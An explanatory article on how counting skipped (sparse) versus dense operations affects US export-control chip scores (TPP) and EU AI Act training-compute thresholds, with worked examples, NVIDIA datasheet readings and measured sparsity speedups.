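# Dense and sparse operation counting in AI compute thresholds

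## What is counted, and why zeros matter

A compute threshold is a cutoff in a law or export rule that classifies AI chips or AI models by an amount of arithmetic. For a chip, the amount is the number of operations it can carry out per second. For a model, it is the number of operations its developer used for training, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs are good. One operation is one multiplication or one addition. An exporter may need a licence to ship a chip that crosses a threshold, and the developer of a model that crosses one may have to notify a regulator and test the model for serious risks.

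Compute thresholds count arithmetic operations as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are harder to measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives several reasons for using this proxy. Training compute (the total number of operations used in training) has tracked capability reasonably well. Developers can estimate it before they start training, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets. It also rises with cost, so the rules apply to the best-funded developers.

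Two careful people counting the operations in the same run may well get different numbers, though everything so far assumes they will agree. Many of the multiplications in AI work have zero as a factor, and a chip built for the purpose can skip them. Many models also leave most of their parts idle at any given moment. Whether to count the skipped operations is a choice, and it can move a chip or a model across a threshold.

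### Who has to count

A chip's exporter is the first to compare it with the US control list, which uses a score called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Exporters can calculate it without testing the chip, because the rule in the Federal Register (2023) uses the theoretical maximum rate, which they can take from the manufacturer's published claims.

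The law firm ArentFox Schiff describes a January 2025 rule that lets certain chip designers clear a chip by submitting a datasheet or other attestation that its score is below the controlled level. In November 2026, another US rule narrowed the ways of clearing a chip and extended the count to data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. That threshold equals the total for 2,500 chips scoring 4,800 each. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres to investigate their customers.

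Developers count the training compute of their own models. In Europe, their practical guide is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), whose annex tells them to estimate that compute to within 30% and to write down their assumptions. That margin covers uncertain records, but it is far too small to cover a disagreement about whether skipped operations count, which changes the total by at least a factor of two. No formal technical standard settles this either. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked for any standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

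A regulator also needs to know which count the developer used before judging whether the figure is right. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market since 2 August 2026. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

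### A rate and a total

Chip rules use a rate, operations per second, while training rules use a total number of operations. The usual abbreviations for the two are easy to confuse. FLOP stands for floating-point operations and is a total count of arithmetic operations on numbers whose decimal point can move. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means floating-point operations per second. Datasheets also use TOPS, trillions of operations per second, often for arithmetic on whole numbers.

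Multiplying a chip's speed by its running time gives the total number of operations it performs. The Federal Register text gives the example of a chip that reaches exactly the US threshold of 4,800 TPP by performing 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At peak speed, it would need more than a thousand years to reach 10^25 operations, the EU's main threshold for models. Ten thousand of these chips would need about 39 days. No real training run keeps its chips at their peak throughout, so training takes longer as utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved, falls. At 50% utilisation, which the European Commission assumes in its sample calculations, the ten thousand chips would need about 77 days.

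The two kinds of rule also treat precision differently. The US TPP score multiplies operations per second by bit length, so 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits score the same as 300 trillion at 16 bits. The Commission's guidelines count every operation in a training run equally, whatever its precision. Converting a TPP score into a training total therefore requires knowing the bit length.

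### The multiply-accumulate

Nearly all the arithmetic in question consists of multiplying matrices by vectors. A neural network stores what it has learned as parameters, most of them arranged in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. It represents the text or image it is processing as a vector, which is a list of numbers. To multiply a matrix by a vector, the hardware takes each row of the matrix, multiplies every entry by the matching entry of the vector, and adds up the products.

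The hardware does this in small identical steps. Each step, called a multiply-accumulate, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total (D = A × B + C). It counts as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The Federal Register text describes this count as the industry's convention for datasheets and uses it in the US score.

The convention slightly overcounts. Adding up four products takes only three additions, and the fourth comes from adding the first product to a running total of zero, but nobody adjusts for this. Reading a figure in multiply-accumulates as a figure in operations is a more serious error, because it makes the result wrong by a factor of two. The most common kind of zero-skipping also changes a chip's figure by a factor of two, so a mistake about units and a mistake about zero-skipping can hide each other.

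### Three ways to skip work

A dense matrix has mostly or entirely non-zero entries. A sparse matrix consists largely of zeros, but the proportion required varies by field. In scientific computing, a Georgia Tech lecture (2024) puts it at well over 90%, and traces the idea to the economist Harry Markowitz, who noticed in the 1950s that most of the coefficients in his models were zero. Storing such a matrix as if it were dense wastes memory and computation. Chip makers, however, call a matrix sparse when only half its entries are zero.

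Skipping a multiplication by zero and the addition that follows it doesn't change the result, because the product is zero and adding zero leaves the running total the same.

Some chips skip zeros that sit in a fixed pattern. The usual pattern is 2:4 structured sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero and the hardware skips half the multiplications. Models do not have this pattern by default, so a developer has to force parameters to zero to create it, which changes the model. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* warns of lower accuracy, extra effort in training and more complicated software. Qualcomm has an interest in saying so because it sells chips on their dense figures, but setting half of a matrix to zero does discard information.

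Zeros can also appear in the data without a regular pattern. Developers create some by deleting unimportant parameters wherever they find them. Others arise when common steps inside a network turn every negative number into zero, and zeros also appear in the correction signals during training. Hardware that exploits these zeros has to find them as it runs. How much computation this saves depends on the model and even on the input, so no single multiplier can describe the savings for such a chip.

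A mixture-of-experts model skips many multiplications even when none of its parameters are zero. The model is divided into many subnetworks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The software doesn't perform the multiplications for the idle experts. If a layer has eight experts of equal size and the router picks two, each token is processed with a quarter of the expert parameters in that layer. The parameters used to process one token are called active parameters, and all those stored in the model are called total parameters. This saving comes from the design of the model and needs no special chip.

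### A worked example

Suppose we multiply a 4×4 matrix, half of whose entries are zero, by the vector (1, 2, 3, 4).

| Row of the matrix | Every step carried out | Zeros skipped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0, 1 | 2×1 + 0×2 + 0×3 + 1×4 | 2×1 + 1×4 | 6 |
| 0, 3, 1, 0 | 0×1 + 3×2 + 1×3 + 0×4 | 3×2 + 1×3 | 9 |
| 0, 1, 0, 2 | 0×1 + 1×2 + 0×3 + 2×4 | 1×2 + 2×4 | 10 |
| 4, 0, 3, 0 | 4×1 + 0×2 + 3×3 + 0×4 | 4×1 + 3×3 | 13 |

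Carrying out every step takes 16 multiply-accumulates, or 32 operations. Skipping the zeros takes 8, or 16 operations, and the results are identical.

The 32 is the dense-equivalent count, which is the number of operations needed if no zero and no parameter were skipped. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, it is 2 × m × n, whatever the entries are. The executed count is the number of operations the hardware carries out, which depends on the chip as well as the matrix. An ordinary chip multiplies the zeros along with everything else and executes all 32 operations, while a chip that skips the zeros executes 16. If a share z of the entries is zero and the chip skips every one, the executed count is (1 − z) times the dense-equivalent count.

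Suppose a chip has four multiply-accumulate units, one for each row, and each unit completes one step per nanosecond. Without skipping, the chip performs all 32 operations in four nanoseconds, so its dense throughput is 8 billion operations per second. With skipping, each unit has only two steps to do, and the job takes two nanoseconds. The units still perform 8 billion operations per second, but a marketing department can divide the full 32 operations by the shorter time and advertise 16 billion. This higher figure, the sparse throughput, includes the skipped operations. Qualcomm gives the example of a processor rated at 50 TOPS dense, which becomes 100 TOPS sparse by the same reasoning.

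Skipping zeros doubles the speed only if the zeros are spread evenly across the rows. If the matrix has eight zeros but one row has none, the unit handling that row still needs four nanoseconds. The other three units finish early and wait, so the job takes as long as it did without skipping, even though half as many operations are executed. Fixed patterns avoid this by giving every unit the same number of operations to skip, which is why a manufacturer can promise a factor of two for them.

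The same two counts apply to a mixture-of-experts model. For any one token, an idle expert is like a block of the matrix that the hardware skips. Counting by active parameters gives roughly the number of executed operations, and counting by total parameters gives the dense-equivalent number. The two counts can differ by much more than a factor of two. The training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, was about a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold by active parameters and about six times the threshold by total parameters.

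A chip's dense throughput is the lower of its two figures, but a training run's dense-equivalent count is the higher of its two. Someone who has learned from chip rules to treat "dense" as the low, reliable number will misread the count if they apply the same habit to models.

### The main lines

Chips and models have separate thresholds, and the EU has two for models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the lower one helps identify general-purpose models, which are those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, or images or video from text. The higher one, 10^25 FLOP, is in Article 51(2) of the AI Act, quoted by Erben and colleagues. A model above it is presumed to have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. US state laws on frontier models, such as California's SB 53, start at ten times that amount.

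| Line | Quantity | Where it applies | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 TPP | Rate of one chip, weighted by bit length | US export rules | Licence needed for many destinations |
| 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | Combined rate that a data centre, or several linked ones, provides to the companies covered | US export rules, since November 2026 | Licence needed to supply the chips |
| 10^23 FLOP | Training total | EU guidelines | Model likely to count as general-purpose |
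| 10^25 FLOP | Training total | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk; duty to notify the Commission |
| 10^26 operations | Training total | US state laws | Model counts as a frontier model |

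## Finding the dense figure in a chip's specifications

To apply a chip threshold, an exporter starts from the peak speed on the manufacturer's datasheet, but many AI chips have two peak speeds listed. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, began publishing a second figure in 2020 with the A100, a GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI work). The A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations per second (312 teraflops, or TFLOPS) on 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA also advertises 624 teraflops, which the chip can reach only on matrices with the 2:4 pattern of zeros.

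### How the pattern doubles the peak

NVIDIA's engineers described the mechanism a year later in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre et al., 2021). A developer has to prepare the model before the chip can use the mechanism. The developer first trains the model in the ordinary way. Software then prunes it by setting the two smallest parameters in each group of four neighbours to zero. The developer then repeats the whole training with those zeros held in place, so that the remaining parameters can make up for the missing ones.

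Suppose one group holds the parameters 0.9, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.7. Pruning turns it into 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.7. The software stores only the 0.9 and the 0.7, each with a two-bit index recording which of the four positions it came from. At 16 bits per parameter, the full group takes 64 bits and the compressed one takes 36, so compression saves 44% of the memory rather than half. A group with three or four zeros is still stored as two values, and the chip still carries out two multiplications for it, so zeros beyond the required two bring no extra speed.

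The chip receives one input for each of the group's four original parameters. If the inputs are 5, 2, 4 and 1, it reads the indices, selects the first and fourth inputs, and computes 0.9 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 5.2. It does not multiply the other two inputs. The original parameters would have given 4.6, and the second training session has to correct errors like this across the whole model.

The A100 uses the same multipliers for dense and sparse multiplication. In dense multiplication, four multipliers handle one group of four values in each step. In sparse multiplication, each group needs only two multipliers, so the same four handle two groups. Half of the operations counted in the A100's 624 sparse teraflops are therefore ones the chip skips.

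Qin (2026) points out in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* that only one of the two matrices in a multiplication can be sparse. The groups of four also have to run in the direction in which the chip adds up the products. The doubling is therefore an upper limit, and it applies only to matrix multiplications in which one matrix is sparse in this way.

### Reading the labels

To find the dense figure, a reader has to check a listed figure's precision, how many chips it covers, and whether a footnote changes its meaning. NVIDIA's specifications for the H100, the A100's successor, list 1,979 teraflops at 16 bits. This is the sparse rate, which is indicated only by a footnote, "with sparsity", and the dense rate is 989 teraflops.

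Newer tables mix conventions, with both rates in some rows and only the sparse rate in others. NVIDIA lists the GB200, a module containing two Blackwell GPUs, at "40 | 20 PFLOPS" for 4-bit numbers (a petaflops, or PFLOPS, is a thousand teraflops). The sparse figure comes first, so each GPU has a sparse rate of 20 petaflops and a dense rate of 10. The 8-bit row has a single number, equal to 10 petaflops per GPU. A comparison table on the news site Wccftech, which unlike NVIDIA puts the dense figure first, lists Blackwell at 5 petaflops dense and 10 sparse for 8-bit numbers, so NVIDIA's single number is the sparse rate.

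For a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the next model, NVIDIA lists 1,440 and 1,080 petaflops at 4 bits. According to a footnote, the first figure is sparse and the second is dense, which works out to 20 petaflops sparse and 15 dense per GPU. For Rubin, the generation now entering data centres, NVIDIA lists the two rates in separate rows, both for NVFP4, its 4-bit number format. "NVFP4 Inference" is 50 petaflops per GPU, footnoted as a "sparse specification", and "NVFP4 Training" is 35, footnoted as a "dense specification".

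| GPU | Precision | Dense peak (TFLOPS) | Sparse peak (TFLOPS) | Sparse ÷ dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16-bit | 312 | 624 | 2 |
| H100 | 16-bit | 989 | 1,979 | 2 |
| B200, as fitted in the GB200 | 4-bit | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 |
| Blackwell Ultra, as fitted in the GB300 | 4-bit | 15,000 | 20,000 | 1.33 |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 35,000 | 50,000 | 1.43 |

A chip's dense figure also depends on the server it's in. In NVIDIA's eight-GPU HGX servers, the B200 and the Blackwell Ultra run somewhat slower, at about 9 and 14 petaflops dense.

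At 16 bits, Rubin's dense figure is 4 petaflops, compared with 2.5 for each GPU in the GB200. Rubin looks slower in the specifications because the convention changed: its row lists the dense figure, while the GB200 table gives a sparse figure that works out to 5 petaflops per GPU.

Consumer graphics cards often have a single "AI TOPS" figure, a name that doesn't indicate the precision or whether the rate is dense or sparse. NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5090 is listed at 3,352 AI TOPS, which is its sparse rate at 4 bits; the dense rate is 1,676. The older RTX 4090 is listed at 1,321, also sparse but at 8 bits. The newer card looks two and a half times as fast, but much of the difference comes from switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers.

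Qualcomm usually quotes dense figures. It says its SA8650P car processor, rated at 100 TOPS, handles up to 30% more inputs per second than a competitor's chip rated at 138 TOPS, but it doesn't specify whether the competitor's figure is dense or sparse. If that figure assumes 2:4 sparsity, the dense equivalent is 69 TOPS, and the SA8650P's higher throughput is unsurprising.

The rows of the specification table for AMD's MI355X can't all be read the same way. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, AMD stopped supporting structured sparsity for the chip's MXFP8, MXFP6 and MXFP4 formats (8-, 6- and 4-bit numbers that share a scaling factor within each small block) to save silicon. The figures for those formats are already dense, so halving them would understate the chip's performance.

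### Why halving the headline figure fails

For the A100, the H100 and the first Blackwell GPUs, halving the sparse figure gives the dense one. This doesn't work for Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit figures, because NVIDIA raised the dense rate by half and left the sparse rate unchanged. According to SemiAnalysis, programmers had largely ignored structured sparsity, so chip designers used the silicon for dense arithmetic.

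Assuming that the sparse rate is always twice the dense rate has led to errors in both directions. A comparison page by Sun correctly gives Blackwell Ultra's dense rate as 15 petaflops but doubles it to get a sparse rate of 30, where NVIDIA's own figure is 20. For Rubin, some third-party pages halved the 50-petaflop figure and gave the dense rate as 25. SemiAnalysis first took the 50 to be dense, then revised the dense rate to 33.3 petaflops, close to the 35 that NVIDIA later published. An error in the dense rate causes the same percentage error in an export-control score calculated from it, so using 25 instead of 35 understates the score by 29%.

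The 25 petaflops is the rate at which Rubin's multipliers execute operations at the sparse peak, assuming that NVIDIA counts skipped operations as it did for the A100. The other half of the 50 petaflops is operations the chip skips. On dense data, the multipliers can execute 35 petaflops. The A100 executed operations at the same rate in both modes, so halving its sparse figure gave the dense one. Rubin's executed rate differs between the modes, so its dense throughput can't be calculated from the sparse figure alone.

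The other rows of Rubin's specifications offer a partial check. Its dense 8-bit rate is 17.5 petaflops, and chips commonly run twice as fast when the numbers have half as many bits, which suggests a dense 4-bit rate of 35 petaflops. This is only a rule of thumb, and NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* puts Blackwell Ultra's dense 4-bit rate at three times its 8-bit rate.

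In the same article, NVIDIA describes Rubin's 35 and 50 petaflops as 3.5 and 5 times Blackwell's performance. Both multiples use Blackwell's dense 10 petaflops as the base, so the 5-times figure compares a sparse rate with a dense one. Comparing the two chips' sparse rates gives 2.5 times.

### What Rubin's adaptive sparsity does

NVIDIA was slow to label Rubin's 50-petaflop figure as sparse. Its main technical post on the platform labels the 35-petaflop figure "dense compute" but the 50 only "Transformer Engine compute", and attributes the higher figure to "adaptive compression". The product page now labels the 50 petaflops as sparse, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* also lists it as "with sparsity".

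The mechanism became clearer in the summer of 2026, through a post on the chip's architecture and then an August talk at Hot Chips, an annual chip design conference. Rubin still uses a 2:4 format but can apply it to activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes an input. On the A100, developers pruned the parameters once, in advance, whereas Rubin drops half of the activations for each input while the model is running.

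NVIDIA describes how this works in attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others:

1. The chip multiplies two dense matrices to get a score for each pair of tokens.
2. As it loads the scores for the next stage, it compresses them into the 2:4 format and records which positions it kept.
3. A function called softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to one, runs on the surviving scores only.
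4. The chip multiplies those weights by a dense matrix, using the recorded positions to select the matching rows.
5. The output is dense, so the rest of the model needs no changes.

This does not speed up the first multiplication. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), NVIDIA says the softmax and the second multiplication become about twice as fast. The company also applies the method to other layers of the model and says most models need no retraining. The method is off unless the operator sets a flag.

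The 50-petaflops peak probably doesn't depend on how many near-zero values the data contain, although the talk described the hardware as skipping them. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, written for SemiAnalysis, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) explain that the chip keeps two values in every group of four and sets the other two to zero. It does so whether the discarded values are tiny or large, unlike a chip designed to find irregular zeros, whose speed varies with the data. The data do affect how much accuracy the model loses. Ibarra and colleagues also write that sparse multiplication runs at twice the dense rate, but NVIDIA's peak figures show a gain of only 43% at 4 bits.

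Rubin's sparse mode also places fewer restrictions than Blackwell's on which values are kept. At 4 bits, Blackwell must keep or drop neighbouring values in pairs, and it keeps two of every four pairs. Rubin can keep any two values in a group of four. Qin calculates that the paired pattern discards about one and a half times as much of the information in typical bell-shaped data as Rubin's does, measured by the squares of the values.

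In July 2026, Ibarra and colleagues objected that NVIDIA had published no accuracy data and that throwing out half the attention scores "is not obviously free". At Hot Chips a month later, NVIDIA showed benchmark results in which sparse models scored about as well as dense ones. It also showed a pair of near-identical generated portraits, which ServeTheHome called "just one handpicked data point".

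Qin's measurements offer some independent evidence, though they come from older GPUs and two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They compare dropping half the values with storing all of them at low precision. Keeping the top two of every four attention scores changed results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by between −3.6 and +1.2 percentage points, and made the models slightly better at finding information in long texts. But dropping half the inputs to Qwen3-8B's ordinary matrix layers cut its GSM8K score by 26 points. These results make NVIDIA's claim that the method preserves accuracy easier to believe for attention than for the other layers to which NVIDIA extends it.

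*VR-SparseQuant* (Khaki, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Rubin's sparse mode without reducing the total number of multiplications. It splits each block of activations into two 2:4 sparse parts, one coarse and one fine, and adds up the results. Each part needs half the multiplications of a dense calculation, so it would be wrong to halve the operation count just because the chip was running sparse instructions. The method improves accuracy because the fine part can correct the largest rounding errors in the coarse part. In the tested matrix multiplications with 16 or more input rows, it took 7–27% longer than ordinary dense 4-bit arithmetic.

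### Measured speedups

A survey, *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), puts the speedup from 2:4 sparsity at nearly a factor of two. This is right for large matrix multiplications in isolation. Mishra and colleagues measured a speedup close to two on the A100 with large 8-bit matrices. One of the sizes they discuss corresponds to a language model processing 40 texts of 256 tokens at once. *SpenseGPT* (2026) also reports that the speedup depends on size, using a B200 and the matrix sizes of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model. Sparse multiplication was up to twice as fast as dense with many inputs at once, but sometimes slower with few.

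Whole models gain less from sparsity. *UniPruning* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, using eight sequences of 128 tokens. The sparse layers ran 1.30 to 1.34 times as fast, but the whole model ran only 1.27 times as fast because sparsity doesn't speed up steps such as softmax and memory transfers. The paper gives the typical speedup from 2:4 sparsity on modern chips as 1.2 to 1.4 times.

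Qin's comparison is the most informative because it also tests the alternative of using numbers with fewer bits. It first timed the matrix multiplications of Llama-3.1-8B at prompt lengths of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Adding 2:4 sparsity to 8-bit arithmetic made them 1.65 times as fast on an L40S, 1.42 times on an H100 and 1.33 times on an RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell workstation card. On that card, sparse 4-bit arithmetic was 1.40 times as fast as dense, although the advertised factor is two.

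Qin then ran complete models on one H100 with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. The sparse model was Sparse-Llama, a version of Llama-3.1-8B pruned to the 2:4 pattern and retrained on 13 billion tokens.

| Model | Reading prompts (thousand tokens/s) | Generating, one request (tokens/s) | Generating, 64 requests (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit dense | 41.4 | 136 | 6,424 |
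| 16-bit sparse | 40.7 | 115 | 6,477 |
| 8-bit dense | 58.9 | 198 | 8,556 |
| 8-bit sparse | 74.6 | 234 | 9,914 |

At 8 bits, sparsity sped up prompt reading by 27% and text generation by 16–18%. At 16 bits, it gave almost no speedup and slowed a single request by 15%. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers without sparsity helped more than adding sparsity at 16 bits, although each doubles the speed listed on a datasheet. Accuracy on GSM8K did not differ significantly among the four versions. As a control, Qin ran the same pruned weights with dense arithmetic. The speedup disappeared, so it came from the sparse hardware rather than another difference between the models.

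Other papers report larger speedups for text generation. *SparseForge* (2026) measured speedups of 1.40 to 1.44 for LLaMA-2-7B on an H800, the H100 variant made for China, using NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM software. *CAST* (2025) used the same software with LLaMA-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and reports some speedups above two. A doubled operation rate can't by itself explain a speedup above two. When a model generates a few tokens at a time, the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, and the compressed format shrinks them to 57% of their size, close to the 36 bits out of 64 in the storage example. *CAST* attributes the excess to lower memory pressure and better use of the chip's fast caches. Users benefit from these speedups, but they are weak evidence for a doubled operation rate because arithmetic wasn't what limited the dense model's speed.

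### Should makers publish sparse figures?

NVIDIA's case is that the speedup is real, and the A100 does finish large, suitably pruned multiplications in about half the time. Mishra and colleagues argue that the savings over the days or months a model is in use make up for the second training session. Their method kept the original training settings and preserved accuracy on many of the standard networks of the time. *SpenseGPT* lists AMD GPUs and Meta's in-house MTIA chips among the hardware that has also adopted the pattern.

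Qin's results add a narrower argument in its favour. Once a model uses the lowest-precision number format a chip supports, sparsity is the next way to get more speed from the same multipliers. On an H100, that format is 8-bit, the precision at which the 27% gain appeared.

Above that point, sparsity compares poorly with lower precision. On all three GPUs that Qin tested, dense 8-bit multiplication was faster than sparse 16-bit multiplication and had between a fifth and a sixteenth of the error. Lower precision rounds every value slightly, and the rounding error roughly halves with each added bit, but pruning deletes half the values, and storing the rest more precisely doesn't recover them. For bell-shaped data, Qin puts the error from 2:4 pruning at 36%, compared with 0.6% for unpruned 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory.

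The second training session is also more demanding now than it was for the networks of 2021. Without it, pruning Llama-3.1-8B at 8 bits cut its GSM8K score from 55% to 3%. Qin's retraining on a billion tokens raised the score only to 31%, and full recovery took the 13 billion tokens used for Sparse-Llama.

SemiAnalysis says that NVIDIA used sparsity to "double marketing FLOPs numbers" while adoption stayed minimal. Ibarra and colleagues write that "nobody used it" on parameters. Sparse-Llama shows that this is an exaggeration, but the maintainers of vLLM and its companion tool LLM Compressor removed support for 2:4 sparsity in 2026 because so few people relied on it. To get the H100's advertised 1,979 teraflops, a buyer now needs a model that has been pruned and retrained for the pattern, and software that can still run it.

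## Calculating total processing performance under US export rules

Under US export rules, a chip's total processing performance (TPP) does not count operations the chip skips, so an exporter can calculate it from the dense figure with a short formula. The formula is in Technical Note 2 to entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the US list of goods under export control. Entry 3A090 covers advanced computing chips, and its full text appears in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes the export rules.

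### The formula, step by step

A chip's TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over its processing units. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. For NVIDIA's A100, the steps are:

1. Find the peak rate at one precision. At 16 bits, each of the A100's 432 matrix units completes 256 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second. That makes 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second.
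2. Double it, because a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. The result is 312 trillion operations per second, the figure on the datasheet.
3. Multiply by the bit length: 312 × 16 = 4,992.
4. Repeat the calculation for every other precision the chip supports, and keep the highest score.
5. If the chip has several processing units, add up their scores.

Datasheets normally include the doubling, so most exporters can start at step 3. An exporter who mistakes 312 for a number of multiply-accumulates and doubles it again gets a score of 9,984. Mistakenly using the A100's sparse figure gives the same score (624 × 16), so an exporter can't tell from the score alone which error produced it.

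The calculation uses the bit length of the larger input to the multiplication. When a chip multiplies 4-bit parameters by 16-bit activations, the bit length is therefore 16. Chips often keep the running total at a higher precision than the inputs, but this doesn't affect the bit length used.

On many chips, step 4 doesn't change the result. The A100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so its 8-bit score (624 × 8 = 4,992) equals its 16-bit score. The A100's datasheet lists 624 twice, as the dense rate at 8 bits and the sparse rate at 16. On newer chips, the choice of precision matters. Blackwell Ultra scores 60,000 at 4 bits but only 40,000 at 8 bits, and Rubin scores 140,000 at 4 or 8 bits but only 64,000 at 16. An exporter who calculated only the 16-bit score, which is enough for the A100, would report less than half of Rubin's TPP.

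Step 5 matters when a chip combines different kinds of unit. Suppose one unit performs 200 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and another performs 250 trillion at 8 bits. Their scores are 3,200 and 2,000, both below the main threshold of 4,800, but the chip's score is their sum, 5,200, which is above it. For a chip with many identical units, the datasheet figure is already the total.

Some exporters don't have the information to calculate total processing performance (TPP). The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) pointed out that a factory that makes chips for other companies may have no datasheet to work from. Since January 2025, such factories have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is controlled unless they can show otherwise. Under the February 2025 text, they could do so with an approved designer's statement of the TPP, or in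 some cases by showing that the packaged chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, a count that doesn't depend on whether the chip skips zeros. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) later gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval.

### The highest claim or the dense figure?

Under point 3 of Technical Note 2, if a chip can process both sparse and dense matrices, its TPP is the value for dense ones. The H100's dense 16-bit rate is 989.5 teraflops, so its score is 15,832. Point 2 seems to conflict with this, because it requires exporters to assume the highest rate that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. (The February 2025 text misprints "a manual" as "annual".) The highest 16-bit rate NVIDIA claims for the H100 is the sparse one, 1,979 teraflops, which would give a score of 31,664.

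Points 2 and 3 don't conflict if point 3 limits the claims to which point 2 applies, so that the exporter uses the highest dense rate the manufacturer claims. Point 2 still has a purpose on this reading, because it prevents exporters from using a lower rate measured in practice. If exporters always had to use the highest claim, dense or sparse, point 3 would have no effect on GPUs advertised with a sparse figure, which are the chips it matters most for. The definition of MacTOPS also supports the dense reading, because MacTOPS is a rate of multiply-accumulate computation and a chip doesn't compute the multiplications it skips.

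Ordinary GPUs clearly meet point 3's condition, since they multiply dense matrices and can also use the 2:4 pattern. For them, the only difficulty is finding a dense figure when the manufacturer advertises only the sparse one. Technical Note 2 gives no method for converting sparse figures to dense ones, but it specifies the theoretical maximum, so a designer can calculate the dense rate from the hardware, as in step 1 for the A100. Other exporters can't safely halve the advertised rate. For Rubin, halving would give a score of 100,000 instead of 140,000.

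### Where the dense rule came from

The dense rule has been in the chip controls from the beginning. It was Technical Note 5 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which created entry 3A090. Technical Note 4 required exporters to use the highest rate the manufacturer claimed, so the apparent conflict between the two notes also dates from 2022.

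The 2022 rule already used a threshold of 4,800, but it called the score "bits x TOPS" and calculated it differently. Operations included whole-number arithmetic and the manipulation of individual bits, and one commenter asked whether this covered any kind of data processing. The bit length was the highest of any input or output. Read literally, this could have doubled the score of a chip that multiplied 16-bit numbers and produced a 32-bit total, although the rule's example scored 16-bit arithmetic at 16 bits. The threshold also applied only to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

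Commenters complained that the calculation was unclear, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed. BIS said it considered writing a practical guide but decided to simplify the formula instead, with help from a technical advisory committee. The October 2023 rule introduced total processing performance (TPP), which counts only multiply-accumulates and ignores the bit length of the output. The rule also dropped the data-transfer condition, which had left powerful chips with slower connections uncontrolled. It kept the provision on dense operations almost word for word as point 3.

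BIS explained many of these choices, but it gave no reason for the dense rule in either its 2022 account of the chip controls or its 2023 account of the new notes. One likely reason is that any model can use a chip's dense throughput, while the sparse rate is available only for suitable models and matrices. Using the dense rate also means that a chip's score doesn't depend on whether its manufacturer advertises sparsity.

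Counting only dense operations halves the scores of many GPUs, but this doesn't necessarily make the rule more lenient for manufacturers, because BIS could set a lower threshold to compensate. The threshold of 4,800 is just below the A100's dense score of 4,992. A rule based on sparse figures could have covered the A100 with a threshold of 9,600. The two rules would have treated all chips alike as long as every chip's sparse rate was twice its dense rate, but they no longer would because the ratio now differs from chip to chip.

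### Performance density and the lower lines

With only a TPP threshold of 4,800, a buyer could get around the rule by combining many smaller data-centre chips into a system as powerful as one built from restricted chips. The 2023 rule therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS wrote that this measure would stop buyers from doing so.

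The area includes only logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips. Memory built into a logic die counts towards the area, but separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory do not, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023). If a manufacturer stacks one logic die on another, both areas count.

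The two measures divide controlled chips into a stricter class, 3A090.a, and a less strict one, 3A090.b.

| TPP | Performance density | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
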